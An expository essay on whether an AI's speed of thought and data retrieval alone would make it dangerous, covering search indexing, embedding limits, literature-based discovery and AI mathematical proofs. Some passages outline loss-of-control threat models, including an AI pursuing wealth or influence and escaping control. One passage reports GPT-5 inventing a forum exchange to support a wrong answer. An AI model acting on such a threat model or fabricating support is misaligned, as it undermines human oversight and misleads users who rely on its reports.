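# Whether superhuman speed of thought and data retrieval would by itself make an AI dangerous

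## The question and its terms

People often argue informally that a fast enough artificial intelligence (AI) would be dangerous. If it could search everything humans have ever recorded and connect what it found within a few seconds, the argument goes, it would know more than anyone alive, and that knowledge would make it powerful and therefore dangerous. The argument assumes that the AI is fast and has broad knowledge, but not that it is wiser than a person or thinks in an alien way.

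According to the blog Wait But Why (2015), people who try to imagine a super-smart computer often start with a mind of human intelligence that runs much faster, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. In a comment, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, seemed tireless and hundreds of times faster than people, so even one that never exceeded human-level ability would look like a genius because it could do so much work. The reader thought that if it had any goal that wealth or influence would serve, it would find a way to acquire them, and that it could hire or persuade people to do any physical work it needed. This argument is more careful than the claim that speed alone makes an AI dangerous, because it depends on the AI having such a goal.

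### The intuition in steps

Speakers who argue about AI leave a lot unsaid. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions they collected, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers voiced more than 90% of their factual claims but left about a third of their causal claims (claims that one thing leads to another) for the listener to fill in. The guests of one podcast are not the public, and the models reconstructed the missing premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, so the percentages are rough. But when Koçak and colleagues looked at what divided optimists from pessimists about human extinction, it was mostly causal claims and forecasts. The first of these is the kind of claim that speakers often skip, which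 is a good reason to write the intuition out in full:

1. The machine can search everything that people have recorded, and connect what it finds, within seconds.
2. So it knows more than any person or organisation.
3. Whoever knows that much can bring about almost anything, so the machine is powerful.
4. Anything that powerful is dangerous, so the machine is dangerous.

There is a jump between steps 2 and 3, from knowing to power, and another between steps 3 and 4, from power to danger.

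Knowledge sometimes gives power directly, as when someone learns the combination to a safe and can open it. But a safe-breaker in prison can't use what he knows about safes. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture largely about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Wilks (2019) imagined leafing through a phone directory with a superfast mind that computes statistics about all the names and addresses. His hands would still turn the pages at their usual speed. Bostrom had written that events in the outside world would seem to unfold in slow motion to a very fast mind, and Wilks suspected him of assuming that a fast mind would also have a fast body. The example is a little unfair to a computer, which can hold the directory as a file and has no pages to turn, but a computer calling the numbers would still have to wait for people to answer.

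The jump from power to danger needs a different kind of support. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the word "hazard" from safety engineering, where it means a potential source of harm, and applies it to what an AI model can do. A model that is good at biology is a hazard in this sense because it can help a malicious person build a weapon as well as help with medical research. Before anyone dies, something has to cause an event such as the release of the agent in Chin's example. The condition "if it had any goal" in the reader's comment belongs here, but the four steps include nothing like it.

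### Abilities, aims and access

The intuition runs several abilities together. An ordinary pharmacy is enough to pull them apart.

*Retrieval* means finding and returning information that someone has already recorded, as when a pharmacist looks up the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. *Association* means connecting separately recorded facts to reach a conclusion or suspicion that nobody has recorded. Suppose a customer's file lists a blood thinner, and the leaflet for the medicine she wants carries a warning against combining it with blood thinners. It follows that she should not take the medicine, even though nobody has written that down. Often association gives only a suspicion. If three customers with the same rash all bought the same hand cream, the cream is worth checking, but it may have nothing to do with the rash.

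*Thinking speed* is the number of successive steps of reasoning that a person or system completes in a given time. To work out a child's dose, a pharmacist goes from body weight to milligrams per day, then to millilitres per spoonful, then to the size of the bottle, and each step needs the result of the one before. If one pharmacist finishes these steps in five seconds and others take a minute, twelve of the slower pharmacists working side by side will fill as many prescriptions in an hour as the fast one, but each dose will still take them a minute to work out. Adding pharmacists increases the number of prescriptions filled without increasing thinking speed in the sense used here.

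*Capability* is what a system could bring about if it, or someone using it, tried. The pharmacist is capable of poisoning half the street, even though the idea has never crossed her mind. *Motivation*, or a system's aims, is whatever its behaviour works towards, whether or not it has feelings or wishes. The pharmacy's stock program orders more aspirin whenever the count falls below forty boxes, so it has an aim in this minimal sense, though nobody thinks it has any desire for aspirin.

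*Access* is the set of actions a system can actually take, given its tools, permissions and connections. A trainee may know as much about morphine as the pharmacist does, but only the pharmacist has the key to the cabinet. Access and capability overlap, since what someone can do depends partly on what they can reach. They are still worth separating because they change in different ways. The pharmacy's owner can take back the key in a minute, but the pharmacist will still know how to use morphine.

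Capability, motivation and access correspond closely to three conditions that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives for people losing control of AI. The system would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The report states that the capabilities alone would not be sufficient. It also divides access into the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, and its permissions, such as an authorisation to move money.

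European law takes a similar approach. Under *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, the risks of general-purpose AI to society increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Misuse, the model's autonomy and its access to tools also influence those risks. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code of practice that accompanies the Act requires companies to consider a model's propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what its setting allows it to do) as well as its capabilities. The European Commission applies the code's safety chapter only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The intuition still has some basis, since the recital treats greater capability as a reason to expect greater risk, but both legislators and scientists have found that they need to consider other factors too.

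### An index, a clerk and a locksmith

When a machine is involved, it is easy to confuse finding information with judging whether it is correct. A library index will find every book on cholera in the building. It will not show which of them are wrong, though a scholar of cholera can often tell.

Wilks used this distinction to criticize an example of Bostrom's. Bostrom imagined extending Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, until it contained the Library of Congress. He judged that it would then be at least weakly superintelligent, because it would know much more than any human and think vastly faster. Wilks replied that Watson ran shallow techniques over a fixed set of documents and had no representation of what the texts meant. He even attributed its quiz victory largely to the buzzer, which Watson could press without waiting for a nerve signal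 to travel down an arm. That seems overstated, since being first to the buzzer helps only a contestant who has the answer. His criticism also doesn't apply unchanged to current language models, which do build numerical representations of text. But he is right on the more modest point that finding a passage and understanding it are different achievements, and that a demonstration of one is weak evidence of the other.

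Speed and cleverness are likewise different abilities. A clerk who stamps a thousand forms before lunch may miss that forty of them are in the same forged handwriting, while a slower colleague notices. Wilks points out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent.

An able person, finally, need not be a hostile one. The locksmith next door could get into every house on the street, and the neighbours sleep perfectly well. They trust the locksmith's aims, and perhaps the police, and the locksmith's skill does not come into it. (Whether very high intelligence would favour some aims over others is a dispute of its own.)

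As a baseline for comparison, the *retrieval-only system* is an imaginary machine that answers any question from the whole human record in a second and does nothing else. It can give the boiling point of mercury or the contents of an archived letter that nobody has opened since 1911. If nobody has ever written the answer down, it returns nothing, because it does not put facts together. It sends no messages, makes no purchases, and carries no project over from one question to the next. This machine does the searching half of step 1 as well as anything could. We can then add other parts one at a time (association, fast reasoning, an aim, a bank account) to find out which of them makes the machine dangerous.

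### What counts as a catastrophe

Almost any useful thing, even a ladder, is dangerous in the everyday sense. The intuition concerns something much larger, for which Chin proposes a threshold of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, are a subset of the risks that meet this threshold. A fraud that empties ten thousand bank accounts falls well short of it, and so does a faulty hospital system that kills a ward full of patients. The disruption criterion is vague, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a month-long failure of the world's payment systems would meet it.

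An AI's capability can lead to a catastrophe through the system's own aims, through a user's aims, or without any person or machine working towards harm. In the first case, the system's behaviour works towards something its makers and users never wanted, and it uses its capability to get there. In the second, a user with a harmful aim gets help from the system, as when a group that wants to start an epidemic gets useful answers from a system that merely answers questions. In the third, many people come to rely on many systems, and the combination breaks down even though each system does its job.

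Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI a little differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their "malfunctions" include both unreliable systems and systems that escape control in pursuit of a misaligned goal. Sorting by aims separates the two, which helps here because speed might matter a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other. Chin makes a similar separation by asking whether a harm is intentional and whether it comes from humans, from AI or from both. Mixed cases remain under any scheme. A person might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case the user and the system have the same aim. The retrieval-only system is simpler because it has no aims by construction, so any harm it causes is either intended by its users or accidental.

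### Two readings of "by itself"

Someone who asks whether speed by itself would make an AI dangerous might be asking whether speed alone is enough, or whether it makes a difference of its own when everything else is in place. These questions can have different answers, so a person who says no to one may not disagree with a person who says yes to the other.

Speed alone passes the *sufficiency test* if a catastrophe would follow from giving a system fast retrieval, fast association and fast thought, and nothing else. "Nothing else" must be read strictly, so it rules out an aim, a laboratory, a bank account or a user with a plan.

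The *slow-down test* starts with a system that causes a catastrophe, either in fact or in a detailed scenario. We then imagine the system slowed to human pace, with its knowledge, aims, users and access unchanged, and ask whether the harm would still occur. If it would not, speed contributed something that the other factors could not supply.

A speeding car illustrates both tests. If someone drives it across a dry salt flat, with nobody else for miles, at several times the limit for a town street until the tank is empty, it normally won't crash. A crash requires something besides speed, such as a bend, a patch of ice or another person, so high speed fails the sufficiency test.

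A driver going twice the limit on a residential street hits a child who steps out from between parked cars. At the limit, with everything else the same, the car would have travelled half as far before the driver's foot reached the pedal. It would then have needed only about a quarter of the braking distance, because the energy the brakes have to absorb grows with the square of the speed. There is a good chance it would have stopped before reaching the child. Speed may therefore have decided whether there was a crash on this street, even though it was not enough to cause one on the salt flat.

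The slow-down test does not always show that speed caused the harm. A poisoner who speeds across town to a dinner party would have killed the guests even if he had kept to the limit. A driver who steers at a crowd on purpose is a harder case. At walking pace he has the same aim but does less harm, because most people have time to step out of the way. The extra seconds would have helped them very little if they had not noticed the car or had nowhere to go. Applying the test to a case like this means asking what the people in the way could have done with the time.

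## What a search of all recorded data can and cannot find

### Reading first, answering later

Search engines can already search a large part of what people have published nearly as fast as the retrieval-only system, because they index the documents in advance.

The obvious way to search is to read everything from the beginning for each question. *Boolean retrieval* (2009), a Cambridge University Press textbook chapter, gives the example of finding which Shakespeare plays contain the words Brutus and Caesar but not Calpurnia. The collected works contain slightly under a million words, so a computer can scan them all. Scanning becomes impractical with an exabyte, which is a million terabytes. A machine that reads one terabyte a second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, for each question. A million such machines working in parallel could finish in one second, but they would all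 be occupied with one person's question during that second.

The alternative is to read the documents once and record where each word occurs. The computer splits every text into words, reduces variants such as "Romans" and "Roman" to one form, and pairs each word with the number of the document that contains it. It then sorts the pairs alphabetically by word and merges the entries for the same word. In the textbook's example, the entry for Brutus lists documents 1, 2, 4, 11, 31, 45, 173 and 174, and the entry for Calpurnia lists 2, 31, 54 and 101. To find the documents that mention both, the computer compares the two lists and keeps the numbers they share, 2 and 31, without opening any of the documents.

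Finding a word in a sorted list is quick because each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries, much as a reader who opens a dictionary in the middle can ignore one side of it. Searching an index of a trillion entries takes at most 40 comparisons, since 2<sup>40</sup> is about 1.1 trillion. If the index grew a thousandfold, the search would take about ten more comparisons, while reading every entry in turn would take a thousand times as long.

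Google says its index covers hundreds of billions of web pages, has an entry for every word on each of them, and takes up well over 100 million gigabytes. The terabyte-a-second machine would need more than a day to scan that much data. A search takes only seconds because the machine consults an index of pages that were read earlier, and a page may have changed since. Google's crawlers, the programs that collect pages, run all the time and return to a page according to how often it seems to change, but the index holds the old version between visits.

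### Searching by meaning

According to the textbook chapter, someone worried about leaking pipelines would also want to see a report on a "pipeline rupture", but the index entry for "leak" does not lead there. Many newer systems therefore search by meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each document into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that can be pictured as the coordinates of a point. The encoder is trained to give texts on related subjects nearby points. In the usual arrangement, described in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the system computes and stores all the document vectors in advance. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the documents whose vectors are closest.

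Representing a whole document as one point limits which combinations of documents a search can return. Suppose there are three documents and each vector is a single number, so the documents lie on a line in the order A, B, C. If the right answers to a question are A and C, no encoding of the question will have them as its two nearest neighbours, because B is always closer than one of them. With two numbers per vector, the documents can be placed at the corners of a triangle, and a search can return any pair.

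In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on search systems that represent documents and queries as vectors of *d* numbers. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents from a collection of *n*, some query must rank exactly that set highest, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest score outside it. The queries for any two different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. A sphere in *d* dimensions has room for only a limited number of points at that spacing, so the number of sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)<sup>*d*</sup>. With γ at 0.1, a billion documents need vectors of at least 81 numbers if each answer consists of ten documents, and at least 6,177 if each consists of a thousand. The largest vectors in research have about 4,096 numbers, and most web-scale systems use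 fewer than a thousand.

This limit is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies to a system that must be able to return every possible set of a thousand documents, and nobody will ever want most of those sets. It also rises slowly as the collection grows. For answers of ten documents, the minimum vector length is 52 numbers at a million documents and 81 at a billion. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for answers of a fixed size, the vector length sufficient for a nearly optimal gap also grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, which helps explain why vector search works on huge collections.

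Working systems fall well short of what the geometry allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short invented profiles of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and two profiles are correct answers. The best single-vector systems struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top hundred results, while an old keyword method came close to a perfect score. But on a version with only 46 profiles, the keyword method's score fell by nearly 90% when the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it was given them together with the 46 original profiles.

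Vectors of just 12 numbers are enough to represent those 46 profiles, so vector size can't explain the failures on them. Wikum and colleagues traced the problem to how the question is encoded. For 20 sets of test questions, they used the known right answers to calculate how well the best possible query vectors could retrieve the stored documents. On nearly all the sets, those vectors would have returned more than 95% of the relevant documents. The encoders they tested rarely returned more than 50%, and often less than 25%, even after training on similar questions.

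One remedy is to store several vectors for each document instead of one. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some collections, single vectors would have to be exponentially long to rank the documents correctly, while sets of vectors stay at a manageable size. The paper also reports a shopping test in which a product must meet several conditions at once, each with alternatives, such as red or blue, and cotton or linen. Even after both kinds of system were trained on the task, those with several vectors did about twice as well as those with one.

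Some of these tests are deliberately hard, and many search systems fetch extra candidates and have a stronger model read through them. Still, the Gemini result shows that a fast search can miss what a full reading finds. The model that read the profiles alongside the questions missed nothing, but it could not reread the whole web for every question. The imaginary retrieval-only system has no such failures, but a real system that "can search everything" does, and its users usually can't tell what it has missed.

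### Looking up and having learned

A chatbot can answer many questions without searching. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a language model until it predicts its training texts well, and the model can then give much of the information those texts contain. But the model does not hold a collection of documents, and an answer produced this way does not come with its source text.

A search can miss a document, or return one that is outdated or false, but the user at least has something to check. A model relying on what it learned in training can give a correct answer with no source, or cite a source that does not exist. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by researchers from OpenAI and several universities, describes how both happened to two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit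 Gopalan. They asked GPT-5, OpenAI's model of that year, a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. At first it gave a wrong answer and supported it with an invented exchange in which one of them had asked the question on an online forum and received that same answer.

When they pressed it further, GPT-5 gave an elegant, correct proof of half of the true answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They were delighted until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the whole result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's half matched Alon's proof exactly. It had probably absorbed the proof in training, although two people can find a natural argument independently. In a fresh attempt, GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, did name Alon's paper.

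### A quiz champion and ten old problems

Watson, which won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was fairly close to a retrieval-only system. Wilks, who traced its methods to the 1990s, argued that a very large memory with an efficient and reliable index matters more than raw speed, since adding processors can always provide more speed. Watson had both the memory and the index to an unusual degree for its time. Winning gave it no influence over anything else, because it could only press the buzzer and answer clues.

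Watson is only weak evidence that retrieval is harmless, because its document collection was small compared with the whole human record and its engineers had given it no means of acting. Adding the Library of Congress, as Bostrom imagined, would have let Watson answer many more questions, but somebody would still have had to ask them and act on the answers.

The Erdős episode of October 2025 shows much better how useful good retrieval can be. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" ones. Bloom called this "a dramatic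 misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised.

Bubeck and colleagues published the details a month later. The researchers had asked GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution to every problem labelled "open", and besides the ten solutions it found notable partial progress on ten more problems. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that mentions many other problems and has about 700 citations. Going through them would have taken a person a very long time, but GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt from a screenshot of the web page. The answer to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that proves a more general result in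 different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Many readers had overlooked it, including the person who wrote the paper's published review. The main work behind the remark was in an earlier paper in German, and GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs so the researchers could check them.

Finding these solutions was useful because it saves people from working on problems that have already been solved. One of the researchers had spent time as a graduate student on another of Erdős's problems before he came across a 1976 paper that solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Bloom rejected the claim but called the literature search "already useful and impressive enough". The references were generally accurate, and the researchers saw no case of GPT-5 presenting a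 false reference as a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. That compares well with the invented forum exchange, but several of the researchers work for OpenAI, and nobody compared the two methods on the same questions.

All ten solutions were already in print, so they added no theorem to mathematics. (GPT-5 also contributed an idea to a new proof, of problem 848.) Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao have since begun to post failed searches too, as evidence that a problem is probably still open. This evidence is useful but weak, because earlier searches had missed all ten solutions.

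GPT-5 also did some work beyond retrieval. On problem 750, it found a paper showing that nearly all the points of certain networks can always be divided into two groups, with no links inside either group. Erdős had asked about a single group without links, containing nearly half the points. GPT-5 pointed out, unprompted, that the larger of the two groups is big enough. The step is easy, but if nobody had written it down, the retrieval-only system would have returned nothing.

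### What no search returns

The retrieval-only system can give the boiling point of mercury because someone has measured and recorded it. It cannot give the boiling point of a compound that no chemist has made, or the depth of the water in a farmer's well this morning if she hasn't checked. Searching faster would not supply these missing measurements. More sensors would supply some of them, but someone would have to install the sensors.

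A search can also miss secrets. Google's crawlers visit publicly accessible pages, so a company's locked files or a private diary normally stay out of its index. We can let the imaginary system have the archived letter from 1911, since anyone who visited the archive could open it. If we also let it have every bank password and military plan, we would be assuming that someone had already broken into the places that hold them, and much of the resulting danger would come from that access. Some secrets are never recorded, such as which house a thief will try next when he has told nobody.

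Recorded data leaves out much practical skill. A bread recipe may call for ten minutes of kneading, but a baker stops when the dough feels right, and few bakers have tried to describe that feeling. Video has captured more of this knowledge than books have, but a person who has watched every video on kneading will probably still make some bad loaves at first. Laboratory work, including weapons work, also depends on such skill, so a published method is not always enough to repeat a result.

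Records can contradict each other. Suppose a parish register gives a man's year of birth as 1811 and his gravestone gives 1813. A perfect search would return both without establishing which is correct. The textbook chapter defines a document as relevant if the user finds information of value in it, so a false document can be relevant too. Counting records would not settle the date, because forty family histories may all have copied the gravestone. A historian might prefer the register because the clerk wrote it soon after the birth, but she would then be weighing evidence as well as looking it up. On the web, site owners also manipulate their pages to rank higher, so a record may appear first because someone manipulated its ranking.

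### The power of a perfect index

A search of recorded data can still be very useful to someone who knows what to ask. Mathematics is close to the best case, because once someone has found a proof there is nothing left to build or practise. The Erdős search also began with hundreds of precisely worded questions that Bloom had collected, and few fields have such a list. Yet it produced only ten solutions, and at the end of that October the site still listed 685 problems as open. These numbers are at best a rough guide to how much unread knowledge exists, since mathematicians had already looked for many of the answers and GPT-5 may have missed others. But they give little support to the idea that most of what people want to know is already recorded somewhere.

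The retrieval-only system adds to what a person can do, but how much it adds depends on the person's other resources. A drug company about to repeat an old safety study might save a year if the search finds the original. Someone without a laboratory could get the same document but do little with it.

Some facts, like the combination of a safe, give power to whoever learns them, but people try to keep those out of any index. Others are valuable only while few people know them. A bargain that anyone can find in a second will not last long, although a person with the only copy of the search system could profit greatly from finding bargains. Some facts can still give power after they are published. When a software company announces a flaw in its product along with the repair, anyone can read about the flaw, and attackers may still be able to use it to break into any computer whose owner has not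 yet installed the repair.

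## Whether connecting known facts yields new power

The retrieval-only system fails when the two halves of an answer are in different papers and nobody has put them together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1986 that libraries must hold many such answers, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Anyone can read the papers, but nobody has noticed what follows from reading both. In Swanson's pattern, one group of researchers links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has linked A to C.

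### Fish oil and cold fingers

Swanson's best-known case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small arteries of the fingers close up in the cold and the skin turns white and numb. Doctors studying it had reported that their patients' blood was often unusually viscous, or thick, and researchers in a different field had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Swanson, who had neither patients nor a laboratory, suggested from reading alone that fish oil might help. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls the work a classic and notes that no earlier publication had directly connected fish oil with Raynaud's.

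The two links did not prove that fish oil would help. The thick blood might have been a by-product of the syndrome, in which case thinning it would not have helped patients' fingers. Similarly, flu raises a thermometer's reading and cold water lowers it, but dipping the thermometer in cold water does not cure flu. Someone had to give fish oil to patients to find out whether it worked.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested fish oil in 32 patients in *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (1989). The patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks, without knowing which, and the researchers tested how they reacted to cold. Among patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, 5 of the 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the cold test, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease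 did not clearly benefit. Because the first group had only 20 patients, the result is modest support for Swanson's idea, and only for Raynaud's without an underlying disease.

### Five quadrillion pairs

Someone who searches a library with a question in mind can immediately rule out nearly everything in it. Without such a question, a person looking for undiscovered links must first decide which papers to compare.

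Suppose there are 100 million papers. A machine that handles a million items a second can go through them one at a time in 100 seconds. But *n* papers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which for 100 million papers is about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. At a million pairs a second, the machine would need about 158 years. If an answer depended on three papers, the machine would have to go through about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> combinations, which would take over five billion years at the same speed.

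For pairs, at least, more computers would solve this. A million such machines would finish in 83 minutes. Nor does anybody have to try every pair, since a program can follow Swanson's pattern and compare only papers that share a middle term such as blood viscosity. (If 10,000 papers on each side mention the term, that still makes 100 million pairs.)

Judging the pairs is harder than counting them. Suppose that one pair in a billion contains a real discovery, and that a filter passes all of these but also wrongly passes one in a million of the others. Out of five quadrillion pairs, it would pass five million real discoveries and about five billion false leads, or a thousand false leads for each discovery. The rates are invented, but any search for something rare has this difficulty, because even a very good filter makes most of its mistakes on the many worthless cases.

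A faster machine would produce the same thousand false leads per discovery, only sooner. A filter that was wrong once in a billion times would cut them to about one. Better judgement or a cheap way to check the leads would therefore help most. Each real discovery would cost about a thousand dollars to find if a check took a dollar of computer time, but about a billion if every check were a million-dollar clinical trial.

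### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models had memorised nearly everything people had written but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with so much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* recalls a quip from that year that the models probably had made such connections, but nobody had asked them. The blog later expressed less confidence in this explanation and relayed Patel's report that he had received no good answers.

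One answer that seems better comes from the writer Scott Alexander, who argued that people don't do this either. They can know two facts without noticing what follows from them. Many English speakers use the word "breakfast" for decades before noticing that it means breaking a fast. On this view, the moderately intelligent person Patel describes doesn't exist. Someone with a hundred million papers in memory would face the five quadrillion pairs too, and would notice only the few that happened to come to mind together.

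The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), put part of the blame on models being idle between questions. A person's mind wanders in the shower and sometimes connects two ideas. Gwern proposed a program that would do this deliberately by repeatedly drawing two concepts from memory, having one model look for a link that isn't obvious, having a second model discard the worthless results, and storing the rest for later rounds. He expected most of the computing to be wasted, because so few pairs would produce a useful idea, and called this overhead a "daydreaming tax". The second model is the filter from the example above, so the scheme depends on how well it recognizes good ideas.

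Researchers have also tested whether a model can join two facts it learned separately. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts, such as whom a made-up person married and where that spouse was born. The models learned both facts, but when asked where the person's spouse was born, they did no better than chance if they had to answer at once. They usually succeeded if they could first write down the spouse's name, and they could answer at once if the two facts had appeared in the same training document.

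Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found more ability of this kind. They trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards the model could identify the unknown city as Paris, though no single training example revealed this. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Together, these experiments suggest that a model can store both halves of an answer without connecting them, and that writing out intermediate steps helps a lot. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which removes one obstacle, but the right two facts still have to come up in the same chain.

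### From easy problems to famous ones

Patel's premise that no model had made a discovery stayed true for about two more years. The first mathematical results were close to Swanson's pattern.

OpenAI's literature search of October 2025 found solutions that were already in print. At the end of November, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours, and this time the proof was new. Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the AI had solved the easier of the problem's two versions, which he compared to a competition question. Tao explained that it was easy because Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, but for years nobody had connected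 the two.

In other proofs from this period, the AI borrowed a method rather than a fact. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a solution that the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt obtained from GPT-5. The solution used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual methods, although no one had yet peer-reviewed it. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists had usually started with the same standard approach, but the model used a formula well known in related parts of number theory.

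People remember the successes, but there were many more failures. In early 2026 Tao put the success rate of AI tools on open Erdős problems at one or two percent. At that rate a company can still announce a new result every week if it tries enough problems and can tell the few correct proofs from the many wrong ones.

The results soon became much harder to attribute to luck or easy problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for flowing fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay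 Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released, a collection mathematicians now call "The Drop". Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in it. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the inputs at which it equals zero, called zeros, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of ½. Most mathematicians had believed him for decades but had not been able to prove it.

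In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it extended earlier work by mathematicians on the zeta function. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions.

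He released about 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary proof. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so exactly that a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

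A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof. All of this was necessary because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and Problem 124 shows how easily a slightly wrong statement can go unnoticed.

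Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

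There is very little doubt that the theorem is true and proved, but human understanding of the proof is far behind. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft written with AI help, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and does not fully prove any of them. As of December, no journal had published a complete readable account, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules date from before AI. They require publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a separate proof of some 940 pages without AI, which became public on the same day as Alpöge's, but he considers it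 far from ready.

Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Both forecasts were years too late, which is a reason to be cautious about arguments that rely on what AI cannot yet discover.

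### Connecting, reasoning and checking

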